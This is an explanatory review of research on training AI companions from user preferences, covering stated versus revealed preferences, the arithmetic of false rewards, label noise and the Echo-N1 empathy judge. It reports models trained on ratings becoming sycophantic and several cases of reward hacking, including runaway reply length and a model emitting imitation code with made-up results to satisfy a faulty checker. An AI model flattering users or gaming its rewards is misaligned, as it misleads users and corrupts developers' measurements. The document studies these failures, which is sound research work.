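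Training on ratings also changed the replies in ways people might not have asked for. The trained models became more sycophantic, agreeing too readily and flattering more, and behaved more like a friend than a tool. Participants gave higher ratings for both traits. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale went with 2.25 more rating points. Yet when people say what they want from AI, truthfulness is among their most frequent answers, and it came first in one international survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). Few users would say they want flattery, but a developer who relied on ratings alone might give it to them anyway. Being specific went with a much larger increase of 4.88 rating points for each step on its scale, so participants weren't only rewarding agreement.

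### Telling an AI what you want, or showing it

So far the stated preferences have been sliders or a few sentences that participants wrote before using a model. People might describe their preferences better if they had time, a clear task and a reason to write carefully. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, gave 267 people all three in a study of decisions about money. Participants chose between two lotteries 13 times. With those choices in front of them, they wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them, knowing that its decisions could affect their pay. They then made 13 new choices themselves.

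One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw the earlier choices and another saw the instructions, and each tried to predict the new choices. With no information about the participant, the model got 65% right. The instructions raised this to 71% and the earlier choices to 74%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions, provided they were between lotteries that people disagreed about. With two choices between lotteries where one was plainly better, the model got only 68% right. The equivalent for a companion would be to show users two replies that reasonable people disagree about, since almost everyone will prefer a kind reply to a rude one.

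Instructions did worse mostly because of how participants wrote them. Descriptions that Claude wrote from each person's 13 choices predicted 73% of their new choices, so words could carry the information. Participants' own instructions were much shorter, averaging 239 characters to Claude's 1,546, and participants wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning than about expected value. The disadvantage of instructions was greatest for people whose choices were hardest to sum up in a rule. For example, someone might choose a certain prize over a 4 in 5 chance of a larger one, but choose a 1 in 5 chance of the larger prize over a 1 in 4 chance of the smaller one. "I like to play it safe" describes only the first choice, even though the person's habit is fairly consistent.

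The better method varied between participants. Choices worked better for 46%, instructions for 28%, and both worked equally well for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which version of the AI should decide for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which isn't reliably more than chance. Letting users choose between "learn from what I say" and "learn from what I do" may therefore not give each of them the method that suits them.

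The lottery results may not apply to emotional support. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, whereas a reply that someone liked after a dull day at work may reveal little about what they'll want after a funeral. The experiment also treats people's later choices as the correct answer. Someone might write "don't just agree with me" because they know they always choose agreement and wish they didn't. By this measure, their instruction would be a failed prediction, even though it could be the most useful thing they told the AI.

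### Choosing a person or an AI

Stated preferences predict better when the question is who to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. The first study, a survey with a final sample of 229, asked about the beliefs behind this choice, and two later experiments repeated the questions. Taken together, the answers showed that people who chose the AI thought it much less judgmental than a human and almost as supportive. People who chose a human expected much more support from a human than from an AI and thought the two equally non-judgmental.

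In Studies 2 and 3, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people, regardless of their choice, to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both the AI and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The final sample contained 944 people who had shared an experience.

Participants who had chosen the AI and got it rated their conversation higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wish to continue than people who talked to a human did. Participants who had wanted a human but got the AI didn't rate it higher, except that they were somewhat more satisfied. That difference appeared only when Shi and colleagues pooled the two studies. The AI's replies don't seem to explain this pattern, since another language model graded them and found no difference in empathy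 between those sent to people who had chosen the AI and those sent to people who hadn't.

People's choice of partner predicted less about how they rated conversations with humans. Those who talked to a human gave about the same ratings whether or not they had asked for a human, and those who had asked for one received less support than they expected. They seem to have made the kind of forecasting error that Wilson and Gilbert study, although the human partner was at a disadvantage as a stranger with five minutes to type.

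Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies in which people tended to choose human empathy, 57% to 62% of the time according to *The AI Empathy Paradox*, a short commentary. The commentary says that people who preferred human replies rated the AI's replies higher. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, the researchers' own account, says more carefully that people rated AI empathy higher when they chose it. Since everyone received what they had chosen, the ratings of AI came from the people most inclined to like it. A companion's existing users are a similar group, so their ratings probably overstate how much someone who would rather have talked to a friend would like the same replies.

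Whether people choose an AI or a human depends on how the question is worded. In Shi and colleagues' first three studies, between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI, the reverse of Wenger and colleagues' result. In the fourth study, participants were asked beforehand, in separate questions, whether they would choose a human and whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues; 82% said yes to a human and only 25% to an AI. The survey didn't specify that the human was a stranger, so people may have pictured a friend or a therapist.

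### How using an AI changes what people say they want

After the five-minute conversations, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Because the assignment was random, the conversation must have caused the difference, and the effect appeared whichever partner people had first wanted. People who had wanted a human also came to expect more support from AI, and by the end they rated it as highly as those who had chosen AI did at the start.

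Answers given a minute after a pleasant chat might not last, and some participants may have asked for the opposite of what they wanted in case the study ignored their choice again. Study 4 therefore ran for 28 days, in collaboration with OpenAI. The 981 people in the final sample talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, they asked participants whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human.

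| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preferences stayed about the same among people who spent a month asking ChatGPT about non-personal matters. Among those who could talk about themselves, more came to want an AI for such conversations, and in the personal group the preference for humans also fell. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but the effect remained when Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference for AI. People whose AI validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose an AI at the end. This correlation doesn't show that validation changed their preference, since people who bring more feelings to a conversation will get more validation. The study also didn't check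 whether people actually turned to the one they said they would choose.

Users' stated preferences can predict what they will favour in a conversation today better than what they will choose a month later. If a developer asks new users whether they want emotional support from an AI, many of those who say no would answer differently after trying it. They would know the product better by then, but using it would also have influenced their answer, so the change doesn't prove that their first answer was a mistake.

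### How much emotion people want in a reply

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of whether people choose an expressive reply over a calm one, which is different from whether they choose an AI over a person. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company used an AI for whatever they needed help with, producing 695 conversations. Before each conversation, they said whether they wanted minimal, moderate or high empathy. Afterwards, they rated every reply they had received.

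People wanted the most empathy with personal problems, less with work problems and the least with information tasks. But the level they wanted did not reliably predict how empathetic they found the conversation (coefficient 0.041, p = 0.325). One bad reply had a much larger effect, lowering the overall rating by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. The AI was never told what level people wanted, so the weak link doesn't show that their stated preferences were useless. A fair test would give people the level they asked for in some conversations and a different level in others.

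Some participants worked out what they wanted only after seeing the AI's replies. One said they had first pictured empathy as a bot saying how hard something sounded and how sorry it was. After their first conversation, and after reading the study's definitions, they said, "I wanted more empathy from the agent but in a more subtle way." They now hoped it would ask questions, validate feelings and give advice at the right times. This person might have chosen high empathy on a settings page both before and after, but meant different things by it. This is only one person, and the definitions may have changed their mind as much as the conversation did. Other participants gave replies lower ratings for lacking things they had never requested. One wanted videos and inspiring talks, but mentioned this only in the ratings.

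No study seems to have directly compared how emotionally expressive people say they like an AI to be with what the same people want when they are upset. Zhang and colleagues' example of a user who likes enthusiasm until a stressful evening is therefore plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Suh and colleagues partly support the idea, because they found that people's wishes vary with the topic. However, their participants could state those wishes just before the conversation, and nobody has yet tested whether an AI that followed them would have done better than one that guessed.

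## How does a wrong preference report become a false reward?

Suppose Zhang and colleagues are right about their stressed user, and a developer has thousands of similar users. These users described what they like in general, but the developer drops that qualification when turning their statements into labels for a reward model.

### From a statement to a habit

Suppose a user writes, "I've messed up the client report and my manager wants to see me at nine." The developer has two candidate replies, an expressive one full of sympathy and exclamation marks, and a calm one that suggests what to bring to the meeting. The user once said they like expressive replies, so an annotator or LLM judge relying on that statement labels the expressive reply as better for this message, even though the user was talking about replies in general.

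The developer then fits a reward model to many such labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of comparisons favours the expressive reply, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 80% of people who send messages like this need calm. Labels that reflected their needs would give p = 0.2 and a gap of −1.39, so the calm reply would score higher. Labels based on the general statement give p = 1, for which the formula has no finite answer, so training keeps widening the gap in favour of the expressive reply until the developer or some other limit stops it.

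*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning that follows. GRPO takes a group of replies to the same message, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three expressive replies get 1 and a calm one gets 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each expressive reply then gets +0.58 and the calm one gets −1.73, so training makes the calm reply much less likely, even if it was the only one that would have helped. Once the policy stops writing calm replies to such messages, every reply gets the same reward, which leaves the algorithm no differences to learn from.

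### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy. In this example, all users say they want expressive replies. A turn is a user's message and the companion's reply, and 30% of turns are stressful. Users need a calm reply in 80% of stressful turns and 10% of other turns. In the rest, they need an expressive reply. The developer rewards every expressive reply and no calm ones.

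An expressive reply is wrong in this share of turns:

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.31

If the companion is always expressive, 31% of its rewards are therefore false and it meets the user's need 69% of the time. A companion that recognised every stressful turn, and was calm in those and expressive in the rest, would do better:

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.87

It would still fail in 13% of turns, because some stressed people want expressiveness and some people want calm on an ordinary day.

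| Policy | Need met in stressful turns | Need met in other turns | Need met overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always expressive | 20% | 90% | 69% |
| Calm in stressful turns only | 80% | 90% | 87% |

Training on the users' statements moves a policy that starts in the first row to the second. The overall result improves by 19 percentage points, but the result in stressful turns falls from 50% to 20%. The average reward also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, so a developer who looked only at averages would conclude that training had worked.

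The harm depends on the assumption that most stressful turns call for calm. If fewer than half did, always being expressive would be better than always being calm, even under stress. That could be true early in a distressing conversation if Huang and colleagues are right that affective empathy should come first, although a reply can be both warm and calm.

### When a guess beats the statement

No developer can recognise every stressful turn. Let h be the share of stressful turns that a detector catches and f the share of other turns that it wrongly flags. The companion is calm when the detector flags a turn and expressive otherwise. It then meets the user's need in this share of turns:

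0.69 + 0.18h − 0.56f

Catching a stressful turn raises the chance of a suitable reply from 20% to 80%. Stressful turns are 30% of the total, so catching all of them would raise the overall rate of suitable replies by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A false alarm on any other turn lowers the chance from 90% to 10%. Those turns are 70% of the total, so false alarms on all of them would lower the overall rate by 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

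A detector that catches 75% of stressful turns and wrongly flags 20% of others reaches 71.3%, slightly better than trusting what users said. One that catches 60% and wrongly flags 30% reaches 63%, which is worse. To break even, the detector's catch rate must be about 3.1 times its false-alarm rate. Even a detector that caught every stressful turn would do worse than trusting what users said if it wrongly flagged more than 32% of the others.

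This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the developer counts stressful turns double, the break-even ratio falls to about 1.6 and the weaker detector becomes worth using. So the developer has to decide how much worse it is to be bubbly with someone who is panicking than to be flat with someone who has good news.

The same arithmetic applies if the detector sets the rewards during training instead of choosing replies afterwards, because the policy will learn the detector's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues want to replace users' statements with an inference from recent conversation, which helps only if the inference is accurate enough.

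### Random errors and systematic ones

Now suppose that annotators know what each user needs but sometimes click the wrong button. Let P be the share of correct labels that would favour a given reply, and e the chance that any label flips. The share of observed labels that favour the reply is then

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

As long as e is below one half, the errors shrink the differences between replies but keep their ranking. A higher P always produces a higher observed share, and if P is above one half, so is the observed share. For example, if 60% of correct labels favour the calm reply (P = 0.6) and 30% of labels flip (e = 0.3), the observed share is 54%. With 100 labels, the wrong reply could easily come out ahead by chance. With 10,000 it almost certainly won't, so collecting more data solves the problem.

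The invented example has a similar average error rate, 31%, but the errors are concentrated in stressful turns, where the label is wrong 80% of the time, compared with 10% in other turns. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but lets the error rate e vary between comparisons. Where e exceeds one half, 1 − 2e is negative and the observed ranking reverses the true one. A developer who knew only the average might correct for random flips at a rate of 31%. Because 31% is below one half, that correction wouldn't reverse any rankings, and the expressive reply would still rank first in both kinds of turn.

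More data makes this worse. A reward model trained on ten stressful turns in which the label favours the expressive reply might still be uncertain, but after ten thousand it won't be. Testing it on new labels doesn't expose the mistake if those labels come from the same statements, because in the example it would predict every one correctly. Lambert makes the related point in his course that developers train reward models to classify preferences accurately, which isn't the same as training a good policy.

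Rad and colleagues offer another way to see why the average misleads. They subtract the share of bad replies that get a reward from the share of good replies that do, and call the difference J. In their mathematical model, training makes the policy worse if J is below zero, but errors only slow improvement if J is above zero. When they trained a small model to write Python code and added errors to its rewards, training switched from helping to hurting at zero, as predicted.

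In the invented example, with a policy that is expressive half the time, J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in ordinary turns and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in stressful ones. The overall J, 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, looks safe because it hides the negative value. The theory describes how replies to a single prompt compete with each other, so good rewards in ordinary turns don't correct bad rewards for replies to someone in distress.

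### The calm reply that gets nothing

Every false-positive reward in the example comes with a false negative, because the developer gives no reward to a calm reply that would have helped a stressed user. The two errors always occur together when users compare two replies, since choosing the wrong one means rejecting the right one. They can occur separately when users react to single replies. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a reply that didn't help, or close the app without responding to one that did.

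Reward hacking also differs from a false-positive reward, because the policy learns it during training, whereas a false-positive reward can be in the data before training begins. Zhang and colleagues ran into reward hacking when they used existing language models to judge whether replies sounded human. The reward kept rising while the policy produced strange text that those models rated as human, although nobody had labelled such text as good. In the invented example, the policy doesn't have to find a weakness like this, because the developer chose to reward expressive replies.

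*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) treats training failures caused by systematic errors, especially false positives, as a special case of reward hacking. That description fits the stressful turns in the example, where the reward rises as the companion meets fewer needs.

But the distinction matters when a developer looks for the problem. Zhang and colleagues could see that the replies were strange, so they collected them as test cases and trained their own judge. An expressive reply to a stressed user, however, looks like any other expressive reply, so a search for odd outputs would miss it. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit the damage, but the labels would still push the policy in the wrong direction.

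### Do false positives do more harm than false negatives?

Several experiments suggest that false rewards harm learning more than missed rewards do, though none of them involves empathy. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), Lin, Baweja and Held trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target and flipped some of its rewards at random. The arm could still learn when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as more failures earned a reward. Lin and colleagues explain that a false reward encourages the robot to keep returning to the wrong place, while after a missed reward it can still learn from other, rewarded successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about rewards from models that interpret images and text.

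Comparing the two kinds of error at the same rate may be unfair, however. If failures are more common than successes, flipping 20% of the failures creates more mistakes than flipping 20% of the successes. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, dealt with this by holding the total amount of error constant while training a language model on arithmetic. The model ended up more accurate when missing rewards made up a larger share of the error and undeserved rewards a smaller share.

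In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often, then used the true answers to correct some of the rewards.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Correcting fewer than a third of the false positives helped as much as correcting all the false negatives, but part of the reason must be that there were more false positives to correct. When the most common answer is wrong, every copy of it is a false positive and every copy of the right answer is a false negative, and the right answer can't have more copies than the most common one. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that a false positive does more harm than a false negative.

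These errors also resemble the errors in preference reports more than random flips do, because they depend on what the model is doing. Egashira and colleagues designed the error pattern themselves. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check, and built specific faults into the checker.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
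| Moderate random errors | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower, but accuracy still rose |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell to nearly zero |

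When the checker rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and another learned to fool the language detector. The two trigger words differed because of the habits that accompanied them. The model that learned to write "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly, while the one that learned to write "python" produced imitation code followed by a made-up result.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether answers with that habit were better or worse than average. By analogy, expressive replies in the invented example are better than average overall, since they meet the need 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the starting policy. But in stressful turns, they are common from the start and meet the need only 20% of the time. In the study, this combination of a common habit and worse-than-average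 answers led to collapse.

The checker's average error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the final result was worse. Training for longer didn't reliably fix the problem. Using a correct checker at every tenth step mostly fixed the runs that would have stalled. In a run that would have collapsed, this worked at every second step but not at every tenth. A companion's developer has no correct checker for what a user needs, and would have to create one by asking users or finding other independent evidence.

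False negatives also do harm. *TinyV* (2025) argues mathematically that a policy learns less at each step when the checker rejects correct answers. The robot arm and the arithmetic models could recover only because some good behaviour still earned a reward. In the invented example, no calm reply ever earns one, so the policy has no other way to learn that calm helps. Egashira and colleagues similarly point out that when a checker rejects every answer in one subject area, the model gets no useful signal there and at best stops improving.

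### Can training correct for unreliable preferences?

Researchers who use preference data generally expect many wrong labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimated error rates from 15% to about 42% in open datasets, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the rate at 39% for HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons. Some of the labels counted as errors may instead reflect disagreement between people.

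Many methods for handling wrong labels assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and researchers often test them under the same assumption. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol, swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a randomly chosen share of pairs. A method could do very well on this test and still fail the stressed user.

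Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when errors depend on the things being compared. They used comparisons between pairs of movements to train simulated robots to walk or run, and made errors more likely for certain pairs, such as ones that looked alike. A leading method for filtering out random errors often did worse on these errors than on random ones. In one running task, it was the best of four methods in only 6% of cases, although the other three had no mechanism for removing errors.

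Errors concentrated in certain comparisons sometimes did less harm than random ones, though the results varied by task. When Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to compare images of a balancing pole, it was wrong 46% of the time, but the policy still learned, while the same rate of random errors ruined training. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one made little difference. When a companion is trained on users' general statements about what they want, however, the errors occur where the choice of reply matters a great deal.

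Xu and colleagues' method can in principle deal with errors like these. For each comparison, it estimates the probability that the label has been flipped. It ignores the label when that probability is one half and can learn from the reverse of the label when it is higher. They tested the method on data in which they had flipped 40% of the labels according to features of the replies. With a small model, it identified the better reply 71% of the time, against 52% for standard training and 54% for the best alternative. But it estimates the probability of a flip from the length of the replies, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model scores them, none of which directly measures whether the user is upset. Adding a measure of stress might help, but the method would still need evidence that the labels in stressful turns are wrong, and in the invented example those labels agree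 with each other perfectly.

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this more directly. Error rates that vary from one reply to the next generally can't be worked out from unreliable labels alone, so their method also uses a small set of labels known to be correct. It estimates how often good replies go unrewarded and how often bad ones are rewarded, then adjusts the training penalty to compensate. To test it, they set aside 5% of the training data as correct and added errors to the rest. On one dataset, the reward model achieved an R² of 0.34, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A version that assumed the same error rate for every reply scored 0.10, and training without correction gave −0.19.

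In an example close to the companion problem, Pan and colleagues compare a reply that offers practical help with one that offers reassurance. They count annotators who choose reassurance as mistaken because the "true preference" is for practical help. But in training a companion, the question in dispute is which reply the user truly prefers. Pan and colleagues also took the correct labels in their experiments from existing ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, whereas a developer would need somebody to judge what a particular user needed at the time.

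Another obstacle is that the correction works only if the two error rates add up to less than 1. In the invented example, good expressive replies are always rewarded, so the first rate is 0, and bad ones are always rewarded too, so the second is 1. The correction divides by 1 minus the sum of these rates, so it would divide by zero. It fails because the label is the same whatever the user needed, so it contains no information about when they needed something else.

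The developer would therefore have to collect new labels for stressful turns instead of repairing the old ones, though a small number might be enough. If someone could reliably judge what users needed in 50 of those turns, about 40 of the labels would favour calm. The developer would learn more from those 50 labels than from ten thousand repetitions of the original statement.

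## How can a reward model infer what a user needs from the conversation?

Zhang and colleagues use a language model as the reward model. It infers what the user needs from their recent conversation, then judges whether a reply meets that need, an approach they call User Context Mining. The model makes a new guess for every message, so the inferred need might be calm guidance tonight and enthusiasm on Saturday. As the break-even calculation showed, the guesses have to be accurate enough to make up for the false alarms.

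### A profile first, then a verdict

Zhang and colleagues train a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, rather than a scalar one, which outputs only a number. The model first describes the user based on the preceding conversation ("dynamic profile inference"), then evaluates whether a reply's approach suits that user at that moment ("alignment inference").

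The judge receives the conversation, any information the system holds about the user and two candidate replies. Its instructions are to write a user profile and a summary of the user's preferences, each up to 100 words. It then analyses both replies for cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy, scores them from 1 to 5 and names the better one. A reply that takes the right approach but has clear flaws gets a 3, and a 5 is meant to be almost impossible to achieve.

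The same principles apply to every user, and they favour some needs over others. The instructions for motivational empathy make emotional acceptance the goal and discourage excessive guidance and overly rational responses, especially when the user needs company. The judge could still score a practical reply higher if the conversation clearly called for one. But the scoring is biased against the stressed user in the original example, who wants calm guidance on what to do, because the developer has built a general belief about distressed people into it.

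### Where the judge's training examples come from

To train the judge, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of replies in which one was better for a particular user. They started with dialogues from human annotators and used a language model to pick out the ones that called for empathy. They then put those dialogues through a process called Critique-Rewrite, run mainly by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the critique step, Gemini describes the user's situation, preferences and sensitivities, and writes guidelines for replying to this person. It then produces five replies, graded from 1 to 5, with a reason for each grade. In the rewrite step, it improves the replies graded 3 or lower and settles on one "golden" version. Zhang and colleagues left the higher-graded replies unchanged because Gemini tended to spoil them by revising them too much. Each training pair consists of the golden reply and a lower-graded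 one.

They used a model because they expected human graders to drift towards their own tastes. Each dialogue's original annotator then checked everything from the critique step. Since annotators wrote the conversations themselves, the person behind the user's messages seems to have checked whether Gemini had understood them. So the method relies on self-report, but about single replies rather than general preferences.

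This is probably a better kind of self-report, because the annotator is looking at real replies to a real message, and most people find it easier to recognise a good reply than to describe one in advance. But the annotator still has to know what they needed, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that people know this. The annotators' check can catch Gemini's mistakes only if they can tell what they needed. If they can, users could perhaps tell too, and a developer might learn a lot by occasionally showing users two replies and asking which one helps.

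Zhang and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. First, a small judge with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) wrote many analyses. The researchers kept those with sound reasoning and the expected verdict, and had people review some of them. They then used the resulting set to train a judge with 32 billion parameters.

### From a verdict to a reward

When the companion itself is in training, it earns the empathy reward by beating a reference answer to the same message:

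empathy reward = 1 if p(companion's reply is ideal) > p(reference is ideal), otherwise 0

Both probabilities come from the judge and depend on the user's latest message and the earlier conversation. The references are Gemini replies that scored 3 out of 5, so the companion has to do better than a passable answer. Zhang and colleagues also removed messages where the companion already reliably beat the reference, since it would have learned little from them.

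If the judge gives the reference a probability of 0.5 for the user with the botched client report, a calm reply at 0.7 earns 1 and an expressive reply at 0.4 earns nothing. A reply at 0.51 would earn as much as one at 0.95. The user's old statement about liking expressive replies no longer determines the reward, but the expressive reply can still get a false-positive reward of 1 if the judge wrongly infers that this user wants excitement.

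A second formula rewards reasoning as well as results:

reward = quality of reasoning × correctness of verdict

Zhang and colleagues introduce this reward for training the judge, although they use the same symbol in the companion's total reward. It multiplies two scores. The verdict scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reasoning scores between 0 and 1, depending on whether the analysis contains the expected steps and follows the instructions. A correct verdict with mediocre reasoning might receive 0.6, while a wrong verdict receives 0 however well it is argued. If the two scores were added instead, a well-argued wrong verdict would still receive some reward.

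The extra term seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the training reward soon levelled off near its maximum, and accuracy on examples held back from training then fell. With the full formula, accuracy kept improving. However, the expected steps reflect the developer's idea of a good analysis, so a judge that scores highly for following them could still misread someone.

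The companion's total reward adds the empathy reward to a human-likeness reward, which a separate judge gives to replies that seem more likely to come from a person than a machine. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of that judge. The version given only the reply caught 90.6% of a set of difficult fakes, while the version also given the conversation caught 31.3%. They chose the second because training with the first produced replies that sounded natural but ignored the logic of the conversation. If both rewards apply to the same reply, a reply that misses the user's need can, by sounding more natural, score as high as one that meets it.

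### The exam candidate

Zhang and colleagues print one of the judge's analyses in full. The user, who is about to take a postgraduate entrance exam, complains of breaking down from all the memorising. The context also gives the user's personality type as INTJ (introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging), one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs types. One reply says this must be tough and overwhelming, and asks whether the user is still memorising. The other says that just hearing about it brings on a headache, calls the memorising torture and offers to find some instrumental music.

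The judge gives the first reply a 3 and the second a 5. According to its analysis, the memorising itself is causing the pain, and the user wants someone to acknowledge this and keep them company, not solve the problem. It rates "torture" as a better match for the user's frustration than the milder "tough". Asking whether the user is still memorising returns them to the task they want a break from, while the music gives them that break.

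That reading is sensible, but one message can't establish it, and the example includes no earlier conversation. The user might have wanted help cutting down the syllabus, or might find a companion with a headache tiresome. The judge's reasoning cites "the new strategy" as the basis for its conclusion, which suggests the inferred need came at least partly from guidance about users in general.

The analysis doesn't appear to use the personality type either. The profile repeats "INTJ", but the analysis never explains how an INTJ might differ from anyone else, and every argument would hold without the label. A stereotype of the type might even have suggested the opposite, that the user wants a better study plan. Ignoring the type may be just as well, because people usually learn theirs from a questionnaire, so relying on it would bring back the kind of self-description that Zhang and colleagues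 distrust.

The verdict also seems to conflict with the original example, because here the judge gives a nearly impossible score to the more dramatic reply to a stressed user. The verdict and the example could each be right about different people, but the judge's fluent explanation isn't evidence that it is right about this user.

### How accurate is the judge?

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on two sets of paired replies, where the preferred reply in each pair was known. The first set used dialogues and labels from the same annotators as the training data. In the second, a different model, Kimi K2, wrote the candidate replies.

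| Reward model | Familiar data | Replies from Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training as a judge | 77.65% | 56.57% |
| Echo-N1's smaller judge (8B) | 83.15% | 53.50% |
| Echo-N1's larger judge (32B) | 93.30% | 69.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.83% | 91.97% |
| WorldPM, a scalar model | 98.00% | 78.29% |

The generative judges had to choose correctly twice, with the order of the replies swapped the second time, so random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so order doesn't affect it and guessing would succeed half the time. Part of WorldPM's lead over the other models therefore comes from an easier test.

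Training improved the larger judge on both sets, but its score fell 24 points when the replies came from an unfamiliar model. This matters because the judge will later have to grade the companion's own replies, whose style changes throughout training. Gemini had no such drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are unreliable judges of empathy even with strong prompts, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's results. Their practical objection, that using Gemini for every reply in training would be slow and expensive, is more convincing. Gemini needed a prompt of thousands of tokens, written with psychologists, and did much worse when the researchers shortened it.

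None of these figures directly measures whether a judge has inferred the user's need. A golden reply that Gemini has polished may differ from a rejected one in wording, warmth and length, among other things, so a judge can choose it without understanding the user. WorldPM came first on the familiar data without writing any user profiles.

### The best score and the worst reward

WorldPM was no longer successful when Zhang and colleagues used it to train a companion. The golden replies were usually longer than the rejected ones, and WorldPM had learned to score longer replies higher, so this was the run in which the companion's replies grew to the length limit.

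PRISM participants liked longer answers, but length may be a poor sign of empathy. Suh and colleagues found no detectable link between the length of an AI's replies and how empathetic real users thought they were, for single replies or whole conversations.

Two changes made WorldPM harder to exploit. Comparing each reply with a reference delayed the runaway growth from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and replacing continuous scores with a win or loss also delayed it. Training with the generative judge stayed stable, and the reward grew steadily. That run also included the human-likeness reward, so it isn't clear how much of the stability came from making the judge reason about the user.

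A developer choosing between these reward models by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one. The same was true of the two human-likeness judges, because the one that detected fakes more accurately was less effective for training.

### Fourteen successes in thirty simulated cases

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished companion on 30 simulated cases built from a library of more than 500 user profiles. One language model plays the user, and another directs the story by introducing memories or making the user more defensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each reply from the companion for progress or harm in understanding, emotional support and encouragement to act. A conversation succeeds if the replies make enough total progress and either mostly push in the right direction or bring the simulated user close to a balanced state.

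Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 cases, or 46.7%, although the case-by-case results seem to list 17. Its base model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded in none, and the commercial model Doubao 1.5 Character succeeded in four. The training changed how the companion behaved in the simulation.

The simulation also has an advantage over real conversations because the judge can see each simulated user's needs and the companion can't. A success therefore means that the companion's replies suited a user whose needs it had to infer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and a larger Qwen model succeeded in nearly every case without this training, so User Context Mining isn't necessary for inferring needs well enough to pass. It may still be a good way to teach a smaller model to do so.

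Zhang and colleagues also traced how each conversation developed. Echo-N1 tended to offer analysis and new perspectives but fall short on emotional acceptance. Although its judge's instructions made acceptance the goal, training with that reward didn't fully produce it. On a private test of memory, consistency and common sense in conversation, Echo-N1 scored 34.55, compared with 45.45 for the base model. A companion that loses track of earlier messages will also be less able to infer anything from them.

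In a separate test of single replies, an LLM judge preferred Echo-N1 to its base model 79.9% of the time and preferred the base model to an intermediate version 64.8% of the time. If a single score for each model explained these choices, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that Echo-N1 beats the intermediate version about 88% of the time. It did so 65.9% of the time, so the judge's preferences depend on which models it is comparing.

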